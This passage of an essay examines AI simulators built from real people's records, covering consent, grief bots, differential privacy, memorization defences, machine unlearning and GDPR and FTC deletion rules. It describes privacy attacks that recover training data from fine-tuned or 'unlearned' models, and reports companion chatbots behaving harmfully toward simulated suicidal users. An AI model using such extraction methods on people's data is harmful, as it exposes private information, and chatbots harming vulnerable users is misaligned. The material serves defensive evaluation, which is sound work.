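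Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. She has a personal interest in the question because someone turned a photo from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She found it invasive even though it might have been labelled as satire. Her discomfort is understandable, but good satire often makes politicians uncomfortable, so their discomfort can't be the test. It would be better to ask whether the imitation comments on its subject, which a "parody" of Taylor Swift that only flirts with its users does not do.

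A biographer chooses each sentence, cites letters that others can check, and signs the book, whereas a simulator generates first-person answers to any question, and its maker may never read them. This difference is a good reason to require labels and to keep private records out of simulators that the public can use, but a weaker reason to ban a simulator for students that is built from published speeches and marks its guesses.

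Imitating the dead in order to mourn them is easiest to defend when the imitation stays private. In 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Joshua Barbeau had used a service called Project December to imitate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, eight years after her death. He gave it a short description of her and some of her old messages, and he found that the conversations eased his grief. She had never agreed to this, but he already had the messages and knew he was talking to a program. Forbidding it would have denied him that relief to protect a wish that nobody knew she had. That reasoning would not justify the company keeping her messages for other purposes or letting strangers talk to her imitation.

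## Technical protections and the withdrawal of consent

The surest way to protect people who never agreed to be imitated is to leave their records out of the simulator. If a developer uses real records, several methods can limit what the simulator reveals, and some also make it easier to remove a person later.

### Invented users

Two recent safety tests of chatbots used invented people instead of real histories. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, which creates 30 simulated users by combining five psychological vulnerabilities, such as mania or insecure attachment, with six things a user might want, such as permission for a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user from a written description in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of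 up to ten turns. In 488 ratings, 27 clinicians gave the exchanges an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1% clearly artificial.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares companion apps with general-purpose chatbots without using anyone's chat history. Its test, MIRROR-Eval, uses six invented people based on clinical research into suicide risk. A language model played each of them at two stages, thinking about suicide and planning it, in 960 conversations of 20 turns. The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general-purpose chatbots.

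Invented users lose some realism. Weilnhammer and colleagues told their simulated users to steer the chatbot towards a failure, so the failure rates do not show how often real users would encounter one. Liao and colleagues had six experts review the definitions of risk and harm, but that review does not show whether the invented people talk like real ones. All six also live and speak as people in Singapore do, and users elsewhere may express distress differently. Designers can include only what they think of, and few would have thought of one Ash user's private code of shapes and colours for self-harm.

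These losses matter less for finding dangerous behaviour than for predicting how often a new version of a chatbot will fail.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the best-established way to train on real records with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much one record can change the result of training. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

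Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that training would produce much the same model with or without the record, and δ is a small allowance for cases where this does not hold.

Developers usually meet this condition by changing how training adjusts the weights. For each example in a batch, the program calculates the adjustment gᵢ that would make the example more probable. It then combines the adjustments as

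(1/B) × [Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σCz]

where B is the number of examples and C is the largest size allowed for any one adjustment. Shrinking the larger ones to that size is called clipping. The last term is noise, in which z is a set of random numbers and σ controls their strength. Thousands of users describe a bad night's sleep, so their adjustments add up and stand out from the noise. If only one user has a sister called Ottilie, the noise largely hides the adjustment for her name.

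#### Protection per session and per person

How much the guarantee protects a person depends on what counts as one record. Suppose a company treats each session as a record and trains with ε = 0.5. Removing one session can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Removing a person with 20 sessions takes 20 such steps, so the factor can reach e^(20 × 0.5) = e^10, or about 22,000.

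Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that someone used the app. Leaving δ aside, a guarantee of 0.5 means that the model can raise this to at most 1.6%, while a guarantee of 10 lets it rise to 99.6%. The allowance for failure also grows, from a δ of 1 in 100,000 for one session to about 1 in 3 for all 20. A real attack might achieve much less than these upper limits, but at 10 the guarantee no longer rules out anything the person would worry about.

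*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that a per-record guarantee gives weaker protection to people who contribute more records. In a mental-health app, those are the people who rely on the app most. A developer can instead treat all of one person's sessions as a single record and clip their combined adjustment, though this usually makes the model less accurate. A simpler option is to use at most two sessions per person, which would limit ε to 1 in this example.

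Even a guarantee per person covers only the user. A woman whose two daughters both write about her appears in two people's records.

#### Attacks on privately trained models

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, tested how well these guarantees work in practice. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a small open model, with and without differential privacy, then tried to tell which texts they had fine-tuned it on. In the strongest attack, the attacker trains a comparison model the same way on similar data. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

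| Training method and data | No protection | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, text unlike the original training data | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| LoRA, text similar to it | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| All weights, text unlike the original training data | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| All weights, text similar to it | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that substantial leakage remains at ε = 8, and they recommend values below 0.1. But some of their scores are too high for leakage alone to explain. If a guarantee of ε = 0.1 holds, an attack that compares random training texts with random unseen ones cannot average an AUC above about 0.55, yet one score is 0.75. The two groups of texts may have differed in some other way, or choosing the best attack settings may have inflated the results. The scores at ε = 8 could have the same problem.

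The result also depends heavily on who is attacking. At ε = 8, an attacker who could compare the model only with the public base model averaged 0.51 to 0.55, little better than guessing. A stranger would be limited to that comparison, but an employee with access to similar chats could train the stronger comparison model.

### Other defences during training and use

Differential privacy restrains training on every example, including the general patterns that the developer wants the model to learn. TRAP, the method that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues developed, tries to restrain only memorization. The developer divides the records into two halves and trains a reference model on one. The model that the developer will release trains on the other half, with this loss for each token:

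−log p + w × max(0, log p − log p_ref − τ)

Here p is the probability the model gives the correct token, and p_ref is the probability the reference model gives it. The second part penalizes the model when it does better than the reference by more than a threshold τ, so nobody has to mark the sensitive words beforehand. Both models can learn how people describe insomnia, so the penalty rarely applies there. But only the model being trained has seen the name Ottilie, so the penalty weakens the pressure to learn it, or reverses that pressure if the weight w is above 1.

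In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia 1B on 20 medical cases and checked whether it had stored each patient's diagnosis. The leakage score below is the worst of four measures, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1. With only 20 patients, scores up to about 0.26 could be due to chance.

| Defence | Error on unseen cases | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, a standard setting with little effect here | 2.28 | 0.90 |
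| TRAP, w = 2 | 2.64 | 0.38 |
| TRAP, w = 4 | 2.92 | 0.24 |
| LoRA alone, rank 64 | 3.11 | 0.24 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 16 | 3.93 | 0.18 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 4.57 | 0.09 |

The error is on a logarithmic scale. Compared with the first row, the typical probability of a correct token was about 30% lower with TRAP at w = 2 and about 90% lower with differential privacy at ε = 8. The small number of cases makes this an unusually hard test for differential privacy, which works better when many people's data can outweigh the noise.

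In the test most relevant to a simulator like DIAL, which used a rank-64 adapter, 20 random four-digit secrets made up 1% of otherwise easy training data. TRAP reduced leakage from 0.51 to 0.14 with almost no increase in error. However, TRAP gives no formal guarantee, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

#### Combining two models

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* describes a defence that operates while the model generates text. The developer trains two models on separate halves of the data and combines their predictions, so a token becomes likely only if both models favour it.

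Suppose there are ten possible next tokens. One model has memorized the right one and gives it a probability of 91%, leaving 1% for each of the others. A second model was not trained on the record and gives each token 10%. Taking the lower probability for each token and rescaling the results to add up to 100% still leaves the memorized token at 53%, because the first model's high probability for that token lowers its probabilities for all the others. Before this comparison, the method divides each model's probabilities by their geometric mean, which brings the memorized token down to 15%. It also resets all but the ten most important differences between each fine-tuned model and the original.

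To test this, the researchers trained models on pairs of invented names and ten-digit ID numbers. The undefended model revealed the full number for 73% of names, and the combined model did so for fewer than 0.1%. The combined model was no less accurate on unseen text, and on mathematics abstracts it scored 50% to the undefended model's 47%, although the undefended model had trained on only half as much data.

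The protection was less complete for ordinary prose. Given the correct text up to each point, the undefended model correctly predicted 84% of the next tokens in abstracts from its training data. The combined model predicted 46%, still above the 38% that the undefended model predicted in abstracts outside its training data. The combination does not protect against someone who steals the files, who can query the two unprotected models separately.

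Both this method and TRAP assume that a person's secrets appear in only one half of the data. If a developer divides sessions at random, someone with 20 sessions will almost certainly have some in each half. Both models could then learn the name of that person's sister, and neither defence would treat it as memorized. Developers should therefore divide the data by person.

### Access limits and tests before release

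A company can make attacks harder by hiding token probabilities, limiting and logging queries, and letting only a few employees use the simulator. It can also store the adapter separately from the histories, so that one stolen password does not expose both. Not disclosing which base model it used would help somewhat, because Marek and colleagues found that attacks work best when the attacker has the same base model. DIAL's developers can no longer do this because they have already named theirs.

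The company should run its own privacy attacks on the simulator before releasing it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues recommend testing the sensitive details directly, comparing them with similar details that were not in the training data, and using more than one measure. A low average error on unseen text is not evidence that the simulator keeps those details private.

Average leakage can mislead too. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical imaging models in which the attack was barely better than guessing overall but identified some patients' data almost perfectly. These patients were disproportionately from under-represented groups. A company should therefore report results for the people most exposed. For a person simulator, the tests should also cover paraphrased stories and prompts that a former partner could write.

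### Withdrawal and erasure in law

Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw their consent at any time. Withdrawal is not retroactive, so training completed while the consent was valid remains lawful. Under Article 17, the person can then require the company to erase their data, unless the company has another legal basis for keeping it. Research is exempt if erasure would make it impossible or seriously impair it, but removing one person from a training set of thousands would rarely do that.

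De-identification can hinder erasure. If a company has destroyed the link between accounts and training sessions, it may be unable to find the sessions of someone who withdraws consent. Article 11 of the GDPR generally excuses the company from acting on that person's request unless they provide information that identifies them in the data. Keeping a well-protected key that links accounts to sessions creates a privacy risk but makes withdrawal possible.

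How much a company can remove depends on where the data have gone.

| Where the data are | How to remove them | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and stored histories | Delete the text, summaries, indexes and logs | Copies at outside providers |
| A private adapter | Delete the file and its backups | Copies that someone took earlier |
| Shared weights | Retrain without the person | Older versions of the model |
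| Simulated conversations | Delete those based on the person's history | Chatbots already trained on them |

Simulated conversations are easy to overlook. If a company trains chatbots on them, as Slingshot did, without recording whose history each conversation came from, it cannot remove the ones based on a particular person. Labelling each conversation with a code for its source would solve this with little effort. The company would still have to decide whether to retrain the chatbots.

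#### Retraining

Retraining without the person's data is the most reliable way to remove them from shared weights. This is usually impractical for a large model's original training, but a simulator takes far less compute to retrain. DIAL's base simulator took only hours to train. The later training rounds and tests would add time, but a company could collect withdrawal requests and retrain every month. Meanwhile, it could stop using those people's histories in prompts. It should also destroy the old adapter, because comparing it with the new one could help someone work out whose data the company removed.

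### Unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result by adjusting the existing weights. One common method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse to make the unwanted records less probable.

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning removes personal details or only hides them. They used LoRA to train DeepSeek-7B on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people until it answered every question correctly. They then applied five unlearning methods to details about a few of these people.

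After unlearning with one form of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But when the researchers made it choose the least probable letter or digit at each position, they recovered nearly 97% of the postcodes, scored character by character. Unlearning had moved the correct characters from the top of the probability ranking to the bottom, where they were just as easy to find.

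Another method taught the model to reply that it did not know. On birth years, this produced an error score of 82%, which fell to 3% when the researchers let the model output only digits that could form a plausible year. A third method, negative preference optimization, resisted these attacks better, but a wider search still came closer to the real postcodes than random guessing did.

The same attacks recovered nothing useful from a model trained without these people's details. This is good evidence that the successful attacks recovered stored information and not just good guesses. But the attacker needed the token probabilities and the format of the answer, and the postcode test covered only five people.

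Other researchers have found different ways to recover information after unlearning. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, asked for the same information in several languages and scripts and found that how much a model had forgotten varied substantially. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, found that compressing a model to four bits per weight, which companies often do to save memory, could restore content that had seemed gone. Hu and colleagues recovered little through compression alone, possibly because they tested short personal details instead of general facts.

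*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) describes two further tests. In one, the tester trains the model briefly on related information and checks whether it recovers the missing details faster than a model that never had them. In the other, a simple classifier tries to predict the details from the model's internal activity. A company that relies on unlearning should run tests like these, but for a simulator, unlearning makes more sense as a temporary measure until the next retraining.

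### One adapter per person

A company can avoid having to remove a person's data from shared weights by never training those weights on it. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) proposes a system in which all users share a base model and a few adapters for subjects such as computer code. The system stores everything it learns from a user in a separate folder of 2 to 5 megabytes, which contains a small private adapter and settings for the user's preferred style. The company can then remove that user's data by deleting the folder.

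Schneider and colleagues tested the removal of a user's folder with four invented users. After removal, the system's output matched that of the unpersonalized system in 82% to 89% of checks. The failed checks are less worrying than they look, because the system used the same shared files in both cases and its output varies randomly. The pass rate fell to between 17% and 24% with a stricter threshold and rose to between 97% and 99% with a looser one. Assurance that removal works depends on keeping personal data out of the shared files, and checking the output cannot show whether someone copied the folder before it was removed.

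That folder is also a much better target for a thief than a shared adapter, and training on so few records increases memorization. In one experiment by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, a model trained for too long on 20 job applicants assigned their secrets about 5,500 times the probability that a reference model did. With 2,198 applicants, the ratio was 2.7. Schneider and colleagues recommend encrypting the folder because a thief might load it directly into a copy of the public base model.

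Another option is to keep the adapter on the person's own device, as *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) suggests. The paper also found that private adapters capture a person's style well but confidently invent facts that are missing from the history, so a stolen adapter could harm its owner with false details as well as true ones.

Sui and colleagues reduce the private part of the model to eight numbers per user, which select and combine patterns stored in shared components. Eight numbers are too few to store a text as long as a diary, and they are easy to delete. But anything the shared components learned from a person's history would remain after that person withdrew consent, which leaves the problem of removing it from the shared weights.

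Private adapters are a poor fit for a simulator of users in general, because the developer wants one model to learn from many people. Training one adapter for each group of users would be a reasonable compromise, since the developer would have to retrain only that group's adapter when someone withdrew.

### Orders to delete a model

US regulators have sometimes required companies to delete whole models. The FTC ordered Everalbum to do so in 2021, and a 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the doorbell company Ring agreed to delete models derived from customers' videos that it had unlawfully reviewed.

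These orders depend on how the company obtained or used the data, so the FTC does not have to prove the disputed point that a model's weights contain personal data. The orders are a blunt remedy because they also destroy what the model learned from people who had agreed.

A user who changes their mind cannot demand such an order. If the training was lawful, the FTC would have little reason to act unless the company had promised to remove people from its models and failed to do so. If the training was unlawful, an order covering every model derived from the data could include chatbots trained on the simulator's conversations as well as the simulator itself, because those chatbots arguably derive from the real conversations used to train it.
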